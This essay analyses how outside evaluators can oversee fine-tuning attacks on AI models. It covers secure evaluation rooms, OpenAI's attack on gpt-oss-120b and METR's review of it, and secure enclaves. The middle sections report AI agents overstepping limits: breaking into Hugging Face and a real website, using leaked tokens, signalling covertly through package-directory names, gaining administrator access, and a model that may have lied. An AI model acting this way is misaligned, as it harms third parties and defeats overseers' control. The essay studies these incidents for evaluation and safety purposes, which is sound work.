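An evaluator working on the premises would have both kinds of access, so she would face a high rating in six of the eight rows, but two of those, manipulation and safety bypass, describe what she came to do. Her changes endanger customers only if the altered model reaches them, so a backdoor harms nobody if she works on a separate copy that the developer later deletes.

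Theft and accidental exposure are more serious risks, and a secure room is meant to prevent them. Hurel and colleagues cite Meta's early LLaMA model, which appeared in full on a public file-sharing network soon after Meta gave it to approved researchers in February 2023.

The ratings are less useful for choosing between a secure room and a fine-tuning interface. Hurel and colleagues count all fine-tuning as changing a model's internals, so uploading a training file falls in the same row as editing the weights directly. They also describe the ratings as indicative, and the ratings don't estimate how often an attack would happen or how much a control would reduce it.

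### What each control costs the test

Vetting evaluators is meant to keep out spies and people likely to sell what they learn. It takes time and shrinks the pool of evaluators, which matters when a test needs one of the few people who understand both virology and model training. If the developer does the vetting, it also gains a veto and could reject a persistent critic on the pretext of security. Government clearance would be fairer, though perhaps slower.

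An isolated network stops both a dishonest evaluator and a misbehaving model from sending the weights elsewhere. It also causes small delays, because the evaluators can't download a missing software package, look up an error message or use their usual AI tools.

A network that lets data out only very slowly would be less inconvenient and still protect the weights, which is why Tlaie and Farrell recommend limiting bandwidth. At 100 kilobytes per second, a 5-megabyte file of results would take 50 seconds to copy out, while a model the size of Inkling 2 Small would take 139 days, or 35 days if compressed to a quarter of its size.

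A two-person rule requires a second person to approve certain actions, such as copying a weight file. It protects against a lone thief or a stolen password. The rule could ruin the test if it covered every training command, because 20 approvals a day at 15 minutes each would take five hours. It adds almost no delay if it covers only copying weights and sending files out.

**Time limits** keep access from lasting longer than it should. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically and limited windows for testing. But a short window also limits the number of attacks evaluators can try. A six-day visit, for example, might leave time for only two attempts, one after the other. A developer can avoid most of this problem by making logins expire every evening and renewing them each morning until the project ends.

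**Session logging** records what the evaluators do, which discourages theft and helps investigators afterwards. It also shows the developer how the evaluators work.

**Output review** covers everything that leaves the room. Its main purpose must be to catch small secrets rather than smuggled weights, which are thousands of times larger than an ordinary set of results. The number of layers in a model fits on one line, and a working recipe for a dangerous version might fit on a page. The reviewer therefore has to read the files, which is slow. The reviewer could also remove an embarrassing result by calling it confidential.

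Hurel and colleagues make the developer alone responsible for all the technical controls in their list, while the developer and the evaluators share responsibility for most of the procedural and contractual ones. This makes sense for security, since the machines belong to the developer, but it also means that the developer runs the systems that control what the evaluators can do.

### Rooms for source code and confidential statistics

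Brundage and colleagues use the term "clean rooms" for isolated environments where people can analyse sensitive information with less risk of exposing it. Courts and statistics offices have used similar arrangements for years.

In American patent cases, one company's expert often has to read another company's source code. Courts commonly have the expert do this in a secured room, on a computer without internet access, and allow only limited printouts. Some orders let the code's owner watch the expert, but only to make sure that nobody copies anything. AI developers could easily accept the same limit on watching outside evaluators.

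National statistics offices let approved researchers analyse confidential records about people and businesses, either in a secure centre or through a remote desktop. The researchers write their own code and may work for months. Before releasing a table, staff check that none of its figures describes so few people that a reader could identify them. Researchers can therefore do serious quantitative work without keeping a copy of the data.

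The output of a fine-tuning test is harder to check than a statistical table. A reviewer can count the people behind a figure in a table, but has no comparable rule for deciding whether a long transcript reveals how a company trained its model. The reviewer's incentives also differ. A statistics office has little reason to care whether a study finds that wages rose or fell, but a developer has a strong interest in whether its model is found to be dangerous. The companies in a patent case also have opposing interests, but they can ask a judge to settle a dispute about what the expert may see. An evaluator in a developer's office has no such recourse unless a contract or law provides it.

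### Outsiders who have worked on developers' systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigators' work during three visits to OpenAI's premises, totalling six days.

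The evaluators analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could run one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its hacking filters off, and OpenAI also gave them a "rail-free" version. But they couldn't query the other, an internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

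METR also spent three weeks attacking the internal systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and did the same at OpenAI with a Redwood employee. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, and METR published the results in March and October 2026.

These cases show that developers will let outsiders work with very sensitive material for days or weeks. METR was studying past behaviour in one case and monitoring systems in the other two, so none of them involved adversarial fine-tuning, and they don't fill the gap that Charnock and colleagues found in white-box testing of closed models. The case for fine-tuning on the premises rests mostly on reasoning about what the arrangement would allow.

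Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation "currently unfeasible" in 2025, but their objection was mainly about international inspections. Governments might fear espionage by foreign inspectors, and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They thought voluntary visits were possible in the meantime, and METR's work suggests they were right.

### How the host can influence the result

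The developer decides how long the evaluators stay. OpenAI and METR first planned a two-day visit, for which OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out gaps in the evidence, OpenAI invited the team back twice, and on the third visit it provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but if it had kept to the original two days, METR would have based its conclusions on a much smaller sample, selected in a way that could easily have made the agents look more focused on hacking than they were.

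The developer can also limit which questions evaluators investigate. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, writes in a summary that their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's planned fixes. In a fine-tuning test, a developer could similarly let evaluators test a model's knowledge of biology but not its hacking skills.

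METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models because the transcripts were far too long for people to read. The team delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and couldn't rule out that the model had lied. Evaluators in a sealed room may face the same problem whenever they need an AI model to grade answers or search through results. They could reduce it by bringing in an open model on a drive.

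Evidence that stays on the developer's premises is hard to check later. METR was unsure which agent had given a particular order because its staff wrote up that episode after they had left. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in public, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR was allowed to say whether the removals mattered, and it reported that, except where noted, they left out nothing important to its conclusions.

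The evaluators' wish to be invited back is the hardest influence to remove. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from admitting outsiders. These concerns affected some of its judgement calls about drafting and redaction, although it stands by its findings. In an online discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader argued that nobody should call such work independent, because future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return for more data. The first reader is right about the incentive but goes too far. The report was clearly more than publicity, since METR reported that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on another company and listed the report's limitations at length.

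Several changes would make a fine-tuning test on the premises more independent:

- The evaluators could keep their test questions outside until training had finished. The host could still record them as they arrived, unless the test ran on secure hardware of the kind in *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which hides the questions from the host and the weights from the evaluator.
- The developer could encrypt the session logs and give the key to a third party, who would open them only if someone suspected theft. This would protect the evaluators' methods better than an open log, and investigators would still have a full record.
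- The people who monitor sessions and review outputs could belong to what Brundage and colleagues call a clean team, whose members see confidential information but stay out of competitive decisions. They shouldn't help to train the next model, since they would know how the evaluators planned to test it.
- The contract could promise a number of completed training runs instead of a number of days. If the developer's machines broke down, the developer would then have to extend the visit.

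None of these removes the wish to be invited back, and only the first does much about a developer that sets out to deceive.

### Containing a model that can hack

A successful attack produces a dangerous model that someone could steal, or that could break into real computers during a test. Keeping the model on the developer's premises helps prevent theft, but whether it can reach real computers depends on the network its tools connect to.

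Outside tests can lead to accidents. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which agents had to break into simulated networks. The institute had turned off the models' hacking filters and turned on internet access so that the agents could find tools as a real attacker would, but the agents had received no explicit rules about using the internet. The institute later identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the model used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view, and registered accounts with outside services.

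The other accident happened at Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI. Irregular meant to run its test offline and told the models they were offline, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

Bringing such tests onto the developer's premises puts the model and the network under one organisation's control, but it doesn't rule out accidents like these. OpenAI's own failure was worse. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the models were running without the hacking safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that OpenAI uses for customers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they could all install software from the same internal package repository. They left messages for one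 another in the names of its directories and used it to reach the internet, with about 1,200 agents taking part.

OpenAI had already had a warning on June 26, when agents gained full administrator access to the repository. OpenAI investigated, replaced the repository with a fresh copy and approved new experiments on July 7. By the next day, agents were using the new copy to communicate.

| | UK AI Security Institute | Irregular | OpenAI |
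|---|---|---|---|
| Route to the internet | Deliberately open | Opened by mistake | Through a package repository |
| What the agents did | Used a leaked token, opened outside accounts and made a server public (GPT-5.6 Sol only) | Broke into a real website and used credentials they found | Broke into Hugging Face and copied private data |
| Response | Noticed three days after the test began; contained about an hour later | Paused the tests; told OpenAI on July 29 | Linked the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, nine days after the main break-in |

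The institute responded faster than OpenAI, but OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, which made suspicious activity harder to trace. The three incidents also don't show which organisation has the better safety record, because we don't know how many tests each ran without trouble. They are, however, evidence against assuming that a developer will contain a dangerous model simply because it built the model.

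Moving the weights into a developer's building wouldn't have prevented the two outside accidents either. OpenAI's models were presumably already running on its own servers, and the agents got out through the networks they attacked, which the evaluators ran.

Developer hosting is also risky because it puts a model trained to hack near the developer's most valuable systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents eventually gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. In a separate test, another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create an administrator login. A room for outside evaluators should therefore have its own machines, with no shared logins and no connection to the rest of the company's systems. Staff should load the software packages before a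 test starts, since a shared repository was the weak point at OpenAI.

How much network isolation matters depends on the test. A model that only answers written questions about biology needs no tools, so it has little opportunity to reach another computer. A hacking agent needs practice machines to attack, and those can sit inside the isolated network. But without the internet, the agent may fail at tasks that a real attacker's agent could complete by downloading a tool, so its failure would be less reassuring. Evaluators could reduce this problem by bringing in offline copies of common hacking tools and documentation, though they would have to guess what the agent might look for.

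## Attacks that the developer runs and evaluators oversee

A developer can also run the fine-tuning attack itself while evaluators oversee it. No one outside the company then needs access to the weights, and the company's own engineers usually know best how to train the model. But they work for a company that wants to release the model, and a half-hearted attack can look much like a thorough one when written up. The value of the arrangement depends on how much the developer lets the evaluators see and decide.

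### Degrees of oversight

Evaluators have the least power when they only read a description of the method, which the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, calls a methodology review. Reviewers consider whether the tests measure the dangerous ability, what they leave out, and whether the scoring and statistics are sound. If a developer planned to train its model on 3,000 multiple-choice biology questions, a reviewer could object that an attacker would need the model to plan experiments, not to choose between four answers. The Forum acknowledges that such a review can't catch mistakes in carrying out the plan. For example, reviewers couldn't tell from the written method that the model's web browser had crashed on every question.

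Reviewers can also propose changes that strengthen the attack if the developer makes them. The Forum therefore recommends holding reviews early, while the design can still change.

Evaluators can contribute more directly by supplying training data or a grader. A biosecurity group might have 500 expert answers that the developer couldn't easily get elsewhere. If the group also controls the grader, the developer can't quietly choose a lenient definition of failure.

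Watching the training runs live helps evaluators catch honest mistakes. An evaluator who sees that the loss has stopped falling can ask for a correction the same day. She also sees failed runs that a final report might omit, but only if the developer tells her about every run.

An evaluator who tests the trained model herself, with questions the developer hasn't seen, doesn't need to trust the developer's scores. She still has to trust that the developer trained the model properly, because a badly trained model would score low on her questions too.

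Finally, evaluators can order repeat runs. The Frontier Model Forum calls this replication testing when outsiders re-run an evaluation, and says they usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They could also choose at random. Suppose a developer reports 20 training runs and has falsified *f* of them. If evaluators pick three and watch the developer repeat them, the chance that they pick at least one falsified run is

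1 − C(20 − *f*, 3) / C(20, 3)

where C(*n*, 3) is the number of ways to choose three runs from *n*. The chance is 89 percent if the developer falsified ten runs, 60 percent if it falsified five, and 28 percent if it falsified two. Spot checks are therefore good at exposing widespread fraud and poor at exposing a single false result. They also can't touch a run that the developer left off the list.

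| What evaluators do | How it can strengthen the attack | What it helps them verify |
|---|---|---|
| Read the method | Only if the developer acts on their comments | Whether the planned test could support the conclusion |
| Propose changes | Fixes weaknesses the developer missed | Little more, unless they see the revised test |
| Supply data or graders | Adds expertise the developer lacks | The scoring, if they control the grader |
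| Watch runs live | Corrects failures before time runs out | Whether those runs follow the plan |
| Test the trained model | Adds their own tools, prompts and retries | The scores |
| Order repeat runs | Adds attempts of their choosing | Whether reported results recur |

A developer can give evaluators any combination of these powers. In the best-documented case, OpenAI let outsiders read its method and propose changes, and one group also tested the attacked model.

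### How OpenAI attacked gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Because publication would let anyone fine-tune the model, the company attacked it first. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's tests.

The team wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to the level that OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls High. In biology, a High model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team tested biology and hacking but not the model's ability to improve AI systems, because the model was far from High in that area and they doubted that a little more training would change that.

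Their imagined attacker understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using the reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models. Few real attackers would have software as good. They don't say how much OpenAI spent or how many training runs it made.

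To remove refusals, the team rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. After minor changes to the training settings, the model refused almost no requests and kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web as it reasoned, because browsing had greatly improved earlier models' scores on tests of biological risk. The training data included public and internal biology datasets, the browsing tasks behind OpenAI's Deep Research product, and the data for removing refusals. The model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI also used its o3 model to insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

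For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model could use a web browser and a terminal with security tools, but OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions. The team used a separate set, Cybench, to decide when to stop training, and saved the professional-level challenges for the final test.

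### The biology results

The team mainly compared the attacked gpt-oss with o3, a stronger closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. They reasoned that if the attacked gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was probably below High as well. They also compared it with three Chinese open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert baseline | Attacked gpt-oss and o3 | Attacked gpt-oss and open rivals |
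|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge: multiple-choice questions on obscure practical knowledge | 80% | One point above o3 | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published protocols | 54% | Below o3 | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response: written answers on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Below o3 | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in protocols that aren't online | 36.4% | Below o3 | Clearly above all three |

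The attack had its largest effect where the released model refused. On Gryphon Free Response, the released model scored zero and the attacked version beat the experts. On the two tests of protocol errors, the attacked version still scored below the experts. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss reports that every model in the comparison scored below even the median expert score of 42 percent on ProtocolQA.

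SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, supplied the outside evidence. SecureBio and OpenAI ran four automated tests on the attacked model, covering dangerous pathogens, molecular biology, virology and rare expert knowledge. On average, the model scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. According to the model card, SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and manual probing, and found the attacked model less reliable and less thorough than o3.

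SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so OpenAI itself compared them with the attacked gpt-oss. It found the two new models competitive and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the danger from open models. SecureBio had found gpt-oss somewhat ahead of the one open rival it tested, so the claim that others had already caught up came from OpenAI alone.

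OpenAI also didn't attack the rival models. It ran them as released, except on one test, where it used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get around refusals. It admits that this understates their worst-case abilities. The error is on the safe side when estimating how much gpt-oss adds, because it makes gpt-oss look further ahead of its rivals than it probably was. But the comparison doesn't show whether gpt-oss is dangerous in absolute terms, since the rivals could be just as dangerous.

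A less expected result was that reducing the biology data in gpt-oss's original training seemed to have given little protection. OpenAI had removed hazardous material from that training data and roughly halved the amount it took from several biology datasets. It hadn't made the same reduction for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After OpenAI removed both models' refusals, they performed about equally well in biology. This also gives little reason to think that an attacker could make gpt-oss much more dangerous just by putting ordinary biology data back.

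### The hacking results

Training on hacking challenges made little difference. The attacked model's score on professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and remained 3 percentage points below o3's, according to the model card. No model succeeded unaided in any of the five simulated networks, which required chaining several steps together.

Wallace and colleagues explain convincingly why the training helped less with hacking than with biology. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, but gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, and the browser hardly helped with them. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of its hacking attempts. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a good approach too soon, and it had already had a lot of training in that sort of work.

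They also tried supervised training on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and software that generated several possible next steps and had the model choose one. Neither raised the score by more than four points.

An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how much this would help, the team fitted the model's results to the formula

success rate after *k* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

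where *p* is the chance that one try succeeds. If *α* is 1, the tries are independent, as in the simple calculation for training runs earlier. A smaller *α* means that later tries tend to repeat earlier mistakes. By this estimate, the model would need 367 tries at each challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. Someone privately searching open-source code for flaws might be able to afford that. Someone attacking a live system would probably attract attention long before.

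OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on whether any model succeeded in the simulated networks when given hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some did, while the model card reports that none did. The team attacked a near-final checkpoint and the card covers the released model, which might explain the difference. Outsiders can't easily check this because OpenAI kept the attacked weights private.

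### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method before the final experiments. It sent them an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of o4-mini, which it had already attacked in a similar way. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers, for an hour according to the model card. METR published its account of the review in October 2025.

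The timing was good. Because METR saw the rehearsal on o4-mini, OpenAI could still change the attack on gpt-oss. The scope was much less generous. OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it:

- improved the attempt to bring out dangerous abilities, or added tests;
- concerned catastrophic risk;
- could be finished within 14 business days, using data that OpenAI could obtain.

An expert who needs an hour per worked answer can write 112 in 14 eight-hour days, so a proposal to commission several thousand new answers would probably have been out of scope, however useful to an attacker. OpenAI also didn't ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the paper assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the weights for others to build on.

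METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Two of the urgent ones concerned ProtocolQA. The earlier o3 model had beaten the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model's classification might depend on that test. METR asked OpenAI to check the test's reliability, and OpenAI fixed a version of the test that had overestimated performance and tested every model again. METR also asked for training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the protocols with deliberate errors, which changed the attack itself for the skill where a null result mattered most.

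The other urgent recommendations were to show how scores changed with more test-time compute, state the attacker's assumed resources, separate refusals from genuine failures, and publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and partly carried out the one on classification criteria.

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones adopted | All adopted |
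|---|---|---|
| Bringing out abilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None proposed | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

METR writes that OpenAI's model card indicated it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's own table shows eight. The difference is probably the recommendation about criteria. OpenAI lists it as implemented, stating that it "clarified the preparedness criteria", whereas METR counts it as only partly met.

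In the card's section on outside feedback, however, nine is the number of urgent recommendations that OpenAI acted on. The section counts 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, 12 of them marked urgent, and reports that OpenAI acted on 11, including those nine. These figures don't quite fit METR's, because if METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and six of the 12 urgent ones, the other reviewers made five recommendations in total but six urgent ones. The two organisations evidently counted or grouped some recommendations differently, and neither published the full list that would settle it.

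### The undisclosed thresholds

METR's disagreement with OpenAI about criteria matters more than the arithmetic. OpenAI told METR that it makes these decisions holistically, considering test results, threats, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

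The choice of threshold could easily change the conclusion. The model card gives two expert baselines for the Tacit Knowledge test. Taking the experts' most common answer to each question gives a score of 80 percent, while an expert at the 80th percentile scores 63 percent. Every model exceeded the lower baseline and none reached the higher one, so readers can't tell whether a model passed without knowing which baseline OpenAI chose.

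OpenAI rejected one of the reviewers' urgent recommendations, which was to stop using ProtocolQA for these decisions because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test provided a unique safety signal and that dropping it would leave a major gap. That answer is reasonable, but ProtocolQA was also the only older test on which o3 fell short of the experts, so OpenAI was defending the test that contributed most to o3 being placed below the threshold. This is less worrying because o3 also fell short on the new TroubleshootingBench.

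METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review its account before publication. It reports that it changed none of its conclusions but made one material edit at OpenAI's request. METR's discussion of the criteria had originally mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, and OpenAI asked METR to remove the mention because it considered the draft confidential. The differences may have been harmless, but readers can't judge them, and the edit concerned the criteria, the subject METR was least satisfied with.

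### How much the review established

The outside reviewers made the attack stronger. They persuaded OpenAI to use better training data and a more reliable version of an important test, and to explain its assumptions. OpenAI also credits them with prompting the new TroubleshootingBench.

Verification was much weaker. METR ran no training, and its published account describes transcripts from o4-mini rather than training records from gpt-oss. METR had no independent way to confirm that OpenAI had used the stated data, trained for as long as planned or reported every run. SecureBio's tests gave outsiders better evidence about the attacked model's scores, but even reliable scores can't show whether another training recipe would have produced a more dangerous model.

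OpenAI's attack also had some technical gaps. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning and reported trying supervised training only for hacking. The experiments with password-locked models suggest that supervised training on correct answers can sometimes recover abilities that reinforcement learning misses. The OpenAI team acknowledges that its datasets were small, that more elaborate agent software might have helped, and that training on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning couldn't. "Worst-case" therefore seems too strong a name for the result of a serious attempt by a well-equipped attacker that had limited time and used mostly one method.

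A Redwood Research employee reached a similar view in the essay *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The employee praised OpenAI's choice of reviewers and tentatively supported the release, but described the effort to bring out biological abilities as low to moderate. They put the chance that gpt-oss would, in retrospect, count as High at perhaps 25 percent, and the chance for o3 at 35 percent. These are one person's guesses, but if they are even roughly right, showing that a model is weaker than o3 is only modestly reassuring.

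### Repeating the attack on public weights

Because OpenAI published gpt-oss's weights, anyone with enough money can test its conclusion. No one can repeat the training exactly, since OpenAI described it only in general terms and kept some of the datasets private. But if another team trained gpt-oss on its own data and the model clearly outperformed OpenAI's fine-tuned version on the same biology tests, that alone would show that OpenAI had underestimated the danger.

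No outside team appears to have published an attempt on that scale, and cost is an obvious reason. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in fine-tuning credits for work on open models. That is generous for an academic project but at most a twentieth of a seven-figure budget, so a team that spent it all and found nothing would have learned little about the attacker OpenAI imagines.

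The lack of a successful challenge is still weak evidence in OpenAI's favour. People have had the weights for more than a year, and a dramatic improvement from a cheap recipe would probably have become known, though one from an expensive recipe might not have, especially if the people who found it wanted to use it.

The possibility of replication also gives a developer a reason to be careful. OpenAI knew that a university group might embarrass it within months by contradicting its results. If it had kept the weights private, it could have published the same paper with much less risk of contradiction, because only its own staff or someone who had stolen the weights could have tried a stronger attack.

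### Other attacks by developers

OpenAI has used parts of the method on closed models. Besides attacking o4-mini, it removed ChatGPT agent's refusals by the same process it used for gpt-oss. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside specialists tried their own biological scenarios on helpful-only versions of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and judged how much each model would help a novice. Having the developer alter the models and outsiders test them is useful. But removing refusals is the easy part of a fine-tuning attack, and OpenAI hadn't trained these models to be as capable as possible in biology.

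Later documents give little sign that this harder kind of attack has become routine for closed models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra mentions that fine-tuning might get more out of the model but doesn't estimate how much more.

In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models for classifying harmful content, both fine-tuned from its gpt-oss models. OpenAI didn't attack them separately. It had added no biology or hacking data, so it decided that the earlier worst-case results still applied. This seems sensible for such a small change, but any weakness in the original attack now affects the safety case for more models.

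Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) describes a less demanding test of a 32-billion-parameter open model for writing and analysing code. Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. Meta intends to include such fine-tuning in later reports.

That assumption is hard to defend for an open model. Removing refusals takes little expertise, and a skilled person can do it once and share the result with everyone. Meta noticed that models sometimes described how to solve a hacking challenge without carrying out the steps, possibly because of their safety training, and acknowledged that fine-tuning would make the test more complete. Meta concluded that the model adds little to existing risks without running the attack most relevant to publishing weights. The conclusion may well be right, since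 the model scored about the same as its open rivals or worse.

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study it ran to bring out the model's worst-case abilities, and credits OpenAI with the framework for this kind of work. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) also describes versions with suppressed refusals, which the company used to estimate hidden abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

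Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in those same subjects, Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. The company lists the fine-tuning study separately from these tests. A safety report can therefore include both outside testing and a fine-tuning attack without outsiders having overseen the attack.

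Thinking Machines Lab changed the order for its next model, offering it through Tinker first so that outside safety testing could finish before the company published the weights, according to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). This gives testers some influence, because a bad result could still stop the release of the weights. OpenAI's reviewers also gave their advice before the release of gpt-oss, but the company's internal Safety Advisory Group made the final judgement that the model was below High.

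### Should a developer attack its own model?

OpenAI's argument for doing so is mainly practical. It says in the same 2025 account of its work with outsiders that an attack like the one on gpt-oss needs infrastructure and expertise that are rare outside the major AI companies. Independent evaluators would probably have run a weaker attack and learned less about the worst case, so OpenAI preferred to have them check its methods and evidence. It hopes to use the approach elsewhere when outsiders can't practically run a test.

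A null result means more when it comes from a strong attacker, and OpenAI's reinforcement learning team is among the strongest. An outside group with a small budget might spend its entire visit fixing software. Having the developer run the attack also keeps the dangerous model, and the method for making it, inside one company.

OpenAI's point about infrastructure is a good reason to use its servers and engineers, but it doesn't show that the developer should also decide what to try and when to stop while outsiders only read and comment. Services like Tinker already let customers design their own training while the provider runs the machines. Evaluators who lack the engineering skills could have the developer's staff carry out their plan.

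The conflict of interest is also unusually hard to police, because a developer can weaken an attack without falsifying anything. Its engineers might try three recipes, get disappointing scores and move on to more urgent work, whereas someone who had stolen the weights would have tried thirty. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, criticizes AI developers for measuring safety privately and against their own standards. The gpt-oss testing was more open, but OpenAI still set the thresholds itself.

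A simple calculation shows what oversight is worth. Let *p* be the chance, before the test, that someone could train a model to be dangerous, and let *m* be the chance that the attack would miss the danger. If the attack never raises a false alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous after a null result is

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability *p* that the model is dangerous is 20 percent before testing, and that a thorough attack misses the danger 10 percent of the time and a half-hearted one 70 percent of the time. If the attack finds nothing, the developer, who knows which kind it ran, should put the remaining risk at about 2 percent after a thorough attack or about 15 percent after a half-hearted one. An outside evaluator who thinks the two kinds equally likely should put the risk at about 9 percent. If oversight makes her 90 percent sure that the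 attack was thorough, her estimate should fall to about 4 percent.

An attack run by the developer can give the developer itself excellent evidence. It gives the public weaker evidence only because the public can't see how hard the developer tried. Oversight is useful to the extent that it supplies this missing information. Methodology review supplies some of it by showing that the plan was good. Live observation and repeat runs would supply more by showing that the developer carried out the plan.

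A developer could partly achieve this without giving up much control. It might reserve a quarter of its training runs for recipes that the evaluators choose and its own engineers carry out. Out of sixty runs, the evaluators would get fifteen attempts with the best available tools. If their recipes consistently produced more dangerous models than the developer's, that would be good reason to doubt the developer's effort.

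Even with these changes, the gpt-oss approach would be harder to apply to a company's most capable closed model. Much of OpenAI's reassurance came from finding that the attacked model was weaker than o3 and that other open models were nearly as good. A new flagship often has no stronger counterpart that the company has already judged safe, and there may be no similar open models. The developer would then have to argue that the attacked model falls below an absolute threshold, and OpenAI did not publish that part of its gpt-oss assessment.

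## Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs of a training run

OpenAI's reviewers improved its attack on gpt-oss, but they could not independently confirm how the company had trained the model. Evaluators who train a model through a developer's interface have the same problem. Two technologies could provide evidence that depends less on the developer's honesty. Some chips can sign a statement of which program they loaded, while hiding the program's data even from the machine's owner. Cryptographic proofs can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it.

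### How a secure enclave works

Normally, whoever owns a computer can see everything on it. A cloud company could read a hospital's patient records while the hospital's program was processing them, or run a cheaper program and send back false results. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that should prevent both. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the hardware encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it.

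Encryption keeps the data secret but doesn't show which program is using it. The enclave needs attestation to show that, and *Double Blind Evals* describes the process in detail. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to make signatures that nobody can forge. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. The chip signs the hashes. A user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with those she expects. She also sends a random number that the signed reply must include, so nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.

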